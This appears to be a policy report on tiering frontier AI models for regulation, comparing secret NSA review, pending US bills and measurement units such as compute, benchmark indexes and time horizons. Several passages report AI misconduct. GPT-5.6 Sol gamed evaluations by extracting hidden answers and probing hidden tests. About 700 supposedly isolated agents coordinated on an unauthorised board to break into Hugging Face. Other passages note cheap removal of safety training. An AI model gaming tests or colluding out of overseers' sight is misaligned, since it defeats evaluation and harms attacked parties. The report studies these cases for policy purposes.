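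The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. Shortly before the release of Mythos Preview, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving officials a say in who gets early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. The dispute doesn't show that officials had a bad motive for the suspension, since the models' abilities were reason enough to worry. But with a published threshold, anyone, including Anthropic, could have checked whether the models met it.

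### The framework since August

The White House finalised the framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and the process had been "productive". The public may never learn whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model.

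The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether a participating developer can also share its model with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose government also tests frontier models.

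Semafor's *View* cites a Politico report that the vetting covers only top-tier products from American developers and exempts "lower-cost AI software". The exemption may cover many open-weight models, since they are often cheap to use. A rule based on cost would have the same weakness as one based on training compute, since a cheap model can still be good at hacking.

Leaving out foreign developers is easier to defend. The US government can't arrange a month's head start with a company that won't cooperate, and it can't offer trusted partners early access to weights that are already public. But an attacker can download a foreign model as easily as an American one, so officials would still need to test foreign models after release. The testing body Demis Hassabis proposed would cover frontier models from any country, open or closed, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls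 for global standards body for frontier AI*. It would exempt only start-up and university models that are behind the frontier.

The framework may not be very voluntary for a large American developer. De Mooy thinks companies have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. After Anthropic lost the use of its best models for 19 days, a rival would have good reason to submit its next model regardless of the order's wording on licensing. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) could describe a bill that requires government approval before release as in effect formalising the administration's current approach.

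### Should the threshold be secret?

The tests are secret mainly because they would reveal what the government knows. As Hickok acknowledges, an adversary who saw the benchmark could work out which attacks American agencies can and can't detect. Developers could also train a model on the test tasks, and its score would then reveal little about its general ability.

The columnist in Semafor defends the secrecy on different grounds. He argues that the government has no real safety standard to hide, because nobody can yet certify a model as safe. In his view, the review gives the government early notice of what is coming, which helps with cyber defence and with its own cyberattacks, and any government would want to keep that secret. This is a fair account of what a 30-day review can achieve, and it weakens the case for relying on the review to protect the public.

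Hickok objects that secrecy leaves almost nobody able to check the NSA's work. People without security clearance may not learn how a model scored, even if they built it or protect important private networks. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the Government Accountability Office a role. Smaller developers and independent researchers can't find out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

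Even the companies that take part will find it hard to check whether the NSA designates models consistently. Suppose the threshold is 60 out of 100 tasks, and two companies' models solve 62 and 64. If the NSA designates only the weaker model, its developer has no way to know that its rival was treated better. Officials could also raise the threshold to 65 to spare both companies, and nobody outside the government would notice.

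Publishing the threshold and keeping the tests secret would resolve much of this disagreement. De Mooy points out that export controls have worked this way for decades. The government publishes the encryption key length or computer performance above which controls apply, so companies can work out their obligations, but it keeps its assessment methods classified. She suggests a public threshold based on computing power or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review, and classified tests for the review itself.

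Such a screen might cover every model that solves at least a quarter of a published set of hacking tasks. A start-up would know that it could go ahead if its model solved 5 per cent of them, and that it should contact the NSA if its model solved 30 per cent. The cutoff should be well below the real threshold, because a model that scores below the cutoff never takes the classified tests. If the published tasks leak into a model's training data, its score will probably rise, which at worst leads to an unnecessary review. A developer that deliberately lowers its model's score is a more serious problem, so officials would need to run some of the tests themselves.

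The public description would be less exact than De Mooy's examples, because a model's hacking ability can't be measured as precisely as the length of an encryption key. OpenAI has still published a description of Critical cyber ability and some of the evidence that Astra reached it. Outsiders can disagree with that decision because they know the criteria OpenAI was supposed to apply. The government could publish a similar description without revealing any test tasks. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework, according to CBS News.

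### Who would classify models under the rival plans

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal, would replace the single secret threshold with several published hazard levels. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The proposal's two precedents are nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels.

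*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, to check during development whether each model's safeguards match its risk. That would shorten the period in which nobody outside the company has examined a new model. But the proposal doesn't specify who assigns a model to a level, whether a company can appeal, or what happens if an examiner and a company disagree just before a release.

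Six months is also a tight deadline. Loss of control has no unit of measurement, whereas the Energy Department can weigh plutonium and divide the amount by a published threshold. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents, as the IAEA did with its radiation categories. But the IAEA had decades of accidents to draw on, and most known incidents with AI agents are recent.

Several other plans would give the government power to stop a release.

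| Plan | Who tests the model | Standard | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Classified cyber threshold | Nobody, under the order |
| Unsigned hazard-level proposal | Federal examiners inside companies | Published hazard levels | Not specified |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
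| American AI Security Act | NSA | Ability to enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | The government, if the developer doesn't follow NSA recommendations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Licence needed before release | The government |
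| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | The government |

Under **Anthropic's draft bill**, whether a developer is regulated depends on its size. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the bill to a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework's rules would cover a developer of very large models only if it has more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company with $300 million in AI revenue and a $600 million research budget would be exempt, even if its model were the most capable in the world at hacking. The limits spare small companies a lot of paperwork, but a company's income is a poor guide to what its model can do.

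The government could block a covered company's model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Because the test is based on risk, a very capable model with good safeguards could stay on the market. The test would be hard to apply to a new model, because officials would have to predict who will use it and what damage will follow. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind to the Commerce Department.

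Only the Commerce Department could then act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending it. Had this been the law in June, the government would have had to make its case against Fable and Mythos in court. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule, but so does any developer that could face an order based on unpublished criteria. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Safak.

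Dario Amodei went further on 30 November, according to Common Dreams. His outline for legislation includes requiring companies to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. This would move the first check from release to the start of training, which makes sense for a danger that begins before a model has customers.

**The American AI Security Act**, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make NSA review compulsory. The Commerce Department would write the rules on which models are covered. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, with the option of another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace the government, MeriTalk reports.

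If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. American chemicals law had a similar rule until 2016, and it let companies benefit when the regulator was slow. Delay is a real risk, since OpenAI took 25 days to classify Astra after suspecting it was Critical, even with its own staff, full access to the model and only one field in doubt. The NSA would have to cover several fields, perhaps for several models at once. A better rule would allow automatic release after a missed deadline only for models that had already passed a quick initial test.

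Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with a Republican among its sponsors, the strongest. Under that bill, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

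Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the full system of tests would begin in September 2028, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. A new model during those 18 months would be in much the same position as Fable and Mythos in June 2026, because officials could stop it before anyone had agreed on the standard it had to meet. Congress could reduce this problem by writing a temporary standard into the act.

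Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed six principles to guide laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. The SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer could still face several definitions of a frontier model at once.

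None of these plans is law yet. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The White House's SI Force, which deals with superintelligence, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own rules, but without a public federal threshold they will have to rely on each company's definition of a dangerous model.

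## Choosing a unit: how one model can fall into different tiers

AI has no standard measure like the A/D ratio for radioactive sources, so anyone setting a threshold for AI models first has to decide what to measure. Companies, governments and researchers have used or proposed five main units, and a model can be above the threshold in one and below it in another.

| Unit | What it measures | Main weakness |
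|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train the model | The same ability takes fewer operations each year |
| Combined test score | General ability, estimated from many tests | A dangerous strength in one field can disappear in the average |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in human working time, that the model can do at a given success rate | The result depends on the success rate and the choice of tasks |
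| Human uplift | How much better people do with the model than without it | Trials are slow, expensive and imprecise |
| Expected harm | The probability of each harm times its severity | Most of the inputs are guesses when the model is new |

### Training compute

Training compute suits a default rule, such as the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because developers know it in advance. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

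Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. The team, from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used a simple equation:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

*C* is a model's capability, on a scale the team built from many test results, and *F* is its training compute. *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. The team estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, with each family trained with one method at several sizes. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

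At that rate, a developer who needs 10²⁵ operations to reach a given capability this year will need about 1.7 × 10²⁴ next year and 2.8 × 10²³ the year after. A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ would cover the first model but miss later models that are equally capable.

A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but nobody knows by how much. Ho and colleagues' estimates of yearly improvement range from none to a factor of 50, largely because the three Llama families gave different values of *k*. The threshold has to fall as methods improve if it is meant to keep covering models with a given dangerous ability, but it has to rise as developers use more computing power if it is meant to cover only the leading models. The EU's definition, which compares models with the most advanced ones, is a reason to raise it.

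Training compute also leaves out the computing that reasoning models do on each question. Ho and colleagues think the spread of these models explains why a forecast made in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress. They excluded models trained to imitate a larger one from their estimate because some of those models' ability may come from the computing spent on the larger model. A rule that counts only the final training run would make such a model look less capable than it is.

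*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, describes METR's investigation of Anthropic. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a regulator who tracked only compute would have missed the change.

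Compute is still a sensible way to decide which models to test first, but falling below the threshold is weak evidence that a model doesn't need testing.

### A combined test score

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks. A single benchmark makes a poor unit because the leading models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by combining results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links them:

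Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model with *C* equal to *D* should score 50 per cent. Epoch estimates all three from all the results at once, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent for each model, because scores outside that range carry little information.

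ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, shows why. Its difficulty is 145.4 and its slope is 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should see its score rise from 25 to 72 per cent. One that improves from 170 to 180 should go from 99.4 to 99.9 per cent, a difference that a single faulty question could hide. Benchmark developers respond by writing harder tests, but few models do well on a new benchmark at first. Ho and colleagues think this leads their method to overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests.

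The index has no natural zero or unit. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same gain as going from 115 to 130.

That objection does not rule out a tier system, which only needs to put models in order and draw a line. Deciding where to draw the line is harder. A regulator who chose 155 could look up how a model at that level should score on each benchmark, but would still not know whether it could help someone make a virus. Epoch AI also refits the index as new results arrive, so a model at 154.8 could rise slightly and cross the line because of other models' results.

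### The average or the highest score

Rating a model with a single score also assumes that its abilities rise together, which is roughly true. Ho and colleagues' method predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, but it misses specialised strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models consistently did better in software than their general scores suggested. The models' weakness in mathematics had nearly disappeared by Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

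The gap is more serious for cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to calculate a separate cyber score. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general one.

Suppose a regulator sets the threshold for the upper tier at 160, and a model scores 150 in mathematics, 150 in software and 171 in cybersecurity. Its average of 157 puts it in the lower tier, but its highest score puts it in the upper one. The highest score is the better guide to danger, because being mediocre at mathematics doesn't make a model any worse at breaking into a hospital's network. An average is also easy to manipulate. If the developer persuades the regulator to include a fourth field in which the model scores 130, the average falls to about 150.

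OpenAI's framework already rates models separately in each field, and a High rating in any one field is enough to require protection of the weights. Other precautions can then depend on the field, so a model with a high cyber score gets filters against hacking requests but not filters that would block biologists.

But the highest of several uncertain scores tends to be too high. Suppose a model's true ability is 5 points below the line in each of five fields, and the standard deviation of the measurement error is 4 points. The chance of crossing the line by accident is about 11 per cent in each field, and about 43 per cent in at least one of them. Every field the regulator adds raises the overall chance. A second test with fresh tasks, only in the field where the model crossed the line, would remove most of the false alarms and add little work.

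### Time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses ability in human working time, which is much easier to understand than an index score. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The model then attempts the same tasks several times each. METR (2026) fits a curve to the results, which is equivalent to:

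Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon (the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time), and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For any other success rate *p*, the horizon is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*). A horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

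Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Suppose a regulator puts every model that can do one-hour tasks in an upper tier. The two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.58, which gives Opus 4.5 a 71 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task. It therefore belongs in the upper tier if the regulator requires a 50 per cent success rate, but not if it requires 80 per cent.

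A 50 per cent success rate is probably enough for misuse, because an attacker can often check whether an attack worked and try again if it didn't. Retrying doesn't always help, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised needs a much higher success rate. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure means very little. METR (2026) estimates that a real measurement would take around 300 varied, almost error-free tasks at each length.

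A model's measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks, even when the model itself stays the same. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and Opus 4.5's by 11 per cent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent (METR, 2026).

Under a tier rule based on the 50 per cent horizon, a model could drop a tier by getting better at easy tasks. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and those failures had made the fitted curve flatter and moved its 50 per cent point to longer tasks.

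Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A regulator should avoid setting a tier boundary between 2 and 30 minutes, because a small gain in ability could move a model across the whole range.

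### A model near the line

METR estimates Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a regulator drew lines at 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, the interval would overlap all five tiers. At 80 per cent success, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model a horizon of 49 minutes on the larger set of tasks, with an interval of 21 to 105 minutes, so it could fall on either side of a one-hour line.

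METR's intervals have more often extended by a factor of about two in each direction. Suppose the line between tiers is at 4 hours and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A regulator could put a model in the upper tier if it measures above 4 hours, or lower that cutoff to 2 hours as a safety buffer.

| True horizon | Chance of upper tier without a buffer | Chance of upper tier with a buffer |
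|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2.5% | 50% |
| 3 hours | 21% | 87% |
| 5 hours | 74% | 99.5% |
| 8 hours | 97.5% | Over 99.9% |

Without a buffer, about a quarter of models with a true horizon of 5 hours end up in the lower tier. The buffer nearly eliminates that mistake, but it also wrongly puts most 3-hour models in the higher tier. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the precautions, since extra monitoring of a few harmless models is a minor burden compared with halting development. Caputo and colleagues, who proposed such buffers, would also require stronger evidence for shrinking them in the higher tiers.

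More attempts at the same tasks wouldn't narrow the interval much. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, because it has only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. Adding long tasks would help most, but that means paying professionals to spend days on each one.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

In June 2026, METR ran its tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It also used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon in three ways. The last column compares the results with an invented threshold of 40 hours, about a working week.

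| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lower |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Upper |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Upper |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it has warned since May that these tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. It instead used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, and so concluded that the model didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The judgement was reasonable, but a regulator with a 40-hour rule would have had no valid measurement to apply it to.

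METR's usual method suits testing whether a model can do research, since copying an answer doesn't show that it can. But if the model copied the answer from files its testers tried to hide, it has shown some skill at breaking through defences, and testers should record that separately for a cybersecurity tier.

Undetected cheating can also make a test score too high, because succeeding by cheating doesn't show that the model can do the task. Such a score isn't a reliable lower bound on ability.

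### Clean tasks and real work

Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer, but much ordinary work has neither. When METR tested other fields, the horizon for visual computer use was 40 to 100 times shorter than the horizon for software.

In November 2026 METR released a new set of results with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure as they improve. One task was to design a new evaluation for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

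Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

This is a strong objection to using horizons to predict how many jobs AI will take over, but it is weaker for some dangerous abilities. A hacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, and a program can check it, so cyberattacks resemble METR's tasks more than most office work does. Naam's criticism is stronger for automated research, which also depends on choosing good questions. A regulator would need to include tasks that test judgement before using a horizon to set that tier.

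### Measured help to people

Many company thresholds, such as OpenAI's High level in biology, concern what a model helps people do. The most direct way to measure this is an uplift trial, in which researchers randomly give some participants the model and compare their results with those of a control group:

Uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes trials in which novices attempt a safe simulation of the main steps in a biological attack. Researchers running such a trial don't have to guess which single skill holds attackers back, but they need laboratories, supervisors and enough participants to detect a difference.

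The best-known example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

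Only nine people completed the sequence, four with AI and five without, which is too few to rule out that the models helped. A rough 95 per cent interval for the uplift runs from −9 to +6 percentage points, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate or cut it to almost nothing. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, a trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

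Even a large trial's results would apply only to the models and participants in it. By the time the results came out, developers had released newer models, including Opus 4.5. The participants were also novices, so the results are weak evidence of how much a model would help a trained biologist with one difficult step.

Because of the cost, the Forum's report suggests saving such trials for models that cheaper tests can't clear. A developer can start by comparing the new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, they can test whether it removes a specific obstacle, such as a lack of laboratory skills. Only a model that removes every known obstacle needs a full simulation. This order is sensible, but it depends on accurate early comparisons, since a model they wrongly clear may never reach the trial.

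### Expected harm

Caputo and colleagues prefer expected harm partly because the nuclear and aviation industries already use it. Expected harm is the only one of the five units that puts a cyberattack and a biological attack on the same scale. It also lets a company compare safeguards. For example, a filter that halves the probability of an attack and a backup system that halves the damage reduce expected harm by the same amount.

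Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity the most promising field for such estimates. Companies and governments have recorded attacks for years, so there is a baseline. They also expect AI to exploit weak systems before well-defended ones, which would produce small incidents that analysts could learn from before a large one. That expectation was reasonable in 2025, but it is less reliable for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which could attack a well-defended browser before its release.

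The memo expresses more doubt about other risks. The possible outcomes of losing control of an AI system vary so much that an average would mean little, and damage to fundamental rights may be impossible to quantify. A company also can't easily find out how many terrorist groups want to use its model or how skilled they are. Caputo and colleagues think governments are better placed to supply that information.

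Even in cybersecurity, errors in the estimates multiply. The first section's hypothetical model, with its weights published, had 200 would-be attackers a year, a one-in-fifty success rate and $10 million in damage per break-in, for an expected loss of $40 million a year. Suppose each of the three figures could be off by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the expected loss could be anywhere from about $6 million to $270 million. With tier lines at $10 million and $100 million, the model could belong in any of three tiers.

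A regulator could apply Europe's rule for microbes and choose the highest tier that the evidence doesn't rule out. But the developer can't find out on its own how many attackers there are or how skilled they are, so the rule would be fair only if the government shared what it knew about them.

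## Fable and Mythos: what counts as one model

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to users it has vetted, who so far are certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Fable and Mythos count as one model in one tier if tiers are assigned to weights, but as two models, possibly in different tiers, if tiers are assigned to products.

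### One set of weights, several products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a third way to use these weights. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. A company that hasn't been through the vetting can therefore have Mythos search its code, even though it can't query the model directly.

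One product can also contain two models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5, the version released in June, sends Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and imitating Fable 5. Someone who tested only the product would therefore underestimate the stronger model, because the weaker one would answer many of the dangerous questions.

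Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to find out what the weights can do, and Fable 5.1 to find out what an ordinary customer will experience. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, but not CB-2. That finding is about the weights, so it applies to both products.

Anthropic tested for manipulation using a "helpful-only" version from training, which has no safeguards. It scored within the range for Tier 2 of Anthropic's manipulation scale. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model was probably too capable for the test and because the people it tried to influence were simulated. Customers cannot buy the helpful-only version, but it is a reasonable guide to what an attacker could get by stealing the weights and removing the safeguards.

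A capability tier should be assigned to a model's weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a thief who copied the weights from either product would get the same model. Both products therefore need the same protection against theft. But whether a stranger should have access to a product depends on its filters and who its users are, so it makes sense to classify each product separately when deciding access.

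The EU's AI Act already classifies both models and systems. It sorts general-purpose models mainly by capability, and AI systems, the products built on them, by how people use them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a system that moves to a higher tier because someone repurposes it for a high-risk area. The model inside can stay the same. The American government did not distinguish between models and systems in June, when its export-control order took Fable off the market along with Mythos.

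### Checkpoints and harnesses

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, at various points in training, and these copies can differ in ability. Anthropic mostly reports results for the final snapshot, but it also gives outside testers other versions, including some that were not trained to avoid harm. A tester's results may therefore describe a version that customers will not use.

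The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on its network range, a simulated network for testing cyberattacks. One checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10. If a regulator set the line between two tiers at a 50 per cent success rate, the checkpoints would fall into different tiers.

Ten runs are too few to show that the checkpoints differ. If both had a 45 per cent chance of finishing on each run, a gap of three or more would appear about 26 per cent of the time. Until somebody does more runs, a regulator should treat the two as one model and use the higher result.

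Changing the harness can make a larger difference, even when the weights stay the same. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing developers, which is reasonable because every developer's model gets the same harness. For a tier based on danger, the higher score is more useful because an attacker will choose the harness that works best.

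### Derivatives of open models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can change them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes how one team spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's open-weight model. Another group showed that about 100 examples could be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

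Toh and Jain conclude that safety tests of an original model don't carry over to its derivatives. This is right for refusals but too strong for abilities. A hundred examples can teach a model to stop refusing but not much virology. If testers measured the original's abilities with its safeguards switched off, the result should be a good guide to the abilities of a derivative that has lost only its refusals.

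Public repositories host millions of models, many of them altered or compressed versions of a fairly small number of originals. Nobody could test them all, so a derivative needs a tier before anyone examines it. The original's tier is the obvious choice. Like a law that controls a whole family of drugs, this rule would cover some harmless derivatives, whose developers would need a way to get a lower tier.

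Choosing a starting tier is harder for a model trained on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1, starting from open weights in Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The largest started with Llama's weights and learned much of its reasoning from R1. If R1 were in a higher tier than Llama, a rule based only on the source of the weights would put this model too low.

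### Hundreds of agents acting together

OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Suppose an attack requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of making each one. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so the chance that at least one of 700 isolated agents succeeds is about 0.07 per cent. If the agents share their discoveries, the chance that the group makes all three is about 99.7 per cent.

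A tier based on tests of one agent would miss this difference. The US Department of Energy lets an operator count two laboratories separately only if material from one can't reach the other, and the Hugging Face agents would have failed a similar test. Testers should therefore run copies of a model together as well as alone, unless its developer can show that the copies can't communicate.

### The European rule for updates

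The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as starting with its large pretraining run. It remains the same model whatever the provider does to it afterward, before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that the original provider's later work never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are therefore one model under the guidelines, and so are the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

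An update therefore never leaves a model without a classification. The provider must keep its documentation up to date and keep assessing systemic risks, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. But a provider could use more compute for later training than for pretraining, and the result would still legally be the same model. The guidelines don't set how often the thorough assessments must happen, so a large gain in ability might not lead to one quickly.

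The rule also affects which models enter the stricter category. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold of 10²⁵, and later adds 3 × 10²⁴ operations of fine-tuning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the model crosses the threshold during fine-tuning and the company has to notify the Commission.

If someone merges two models, the merged model's total includes the compute used to make each of them. Merging two models that took 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, even though merging takes almost no compute and might not produce a better model.

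### The one-third test

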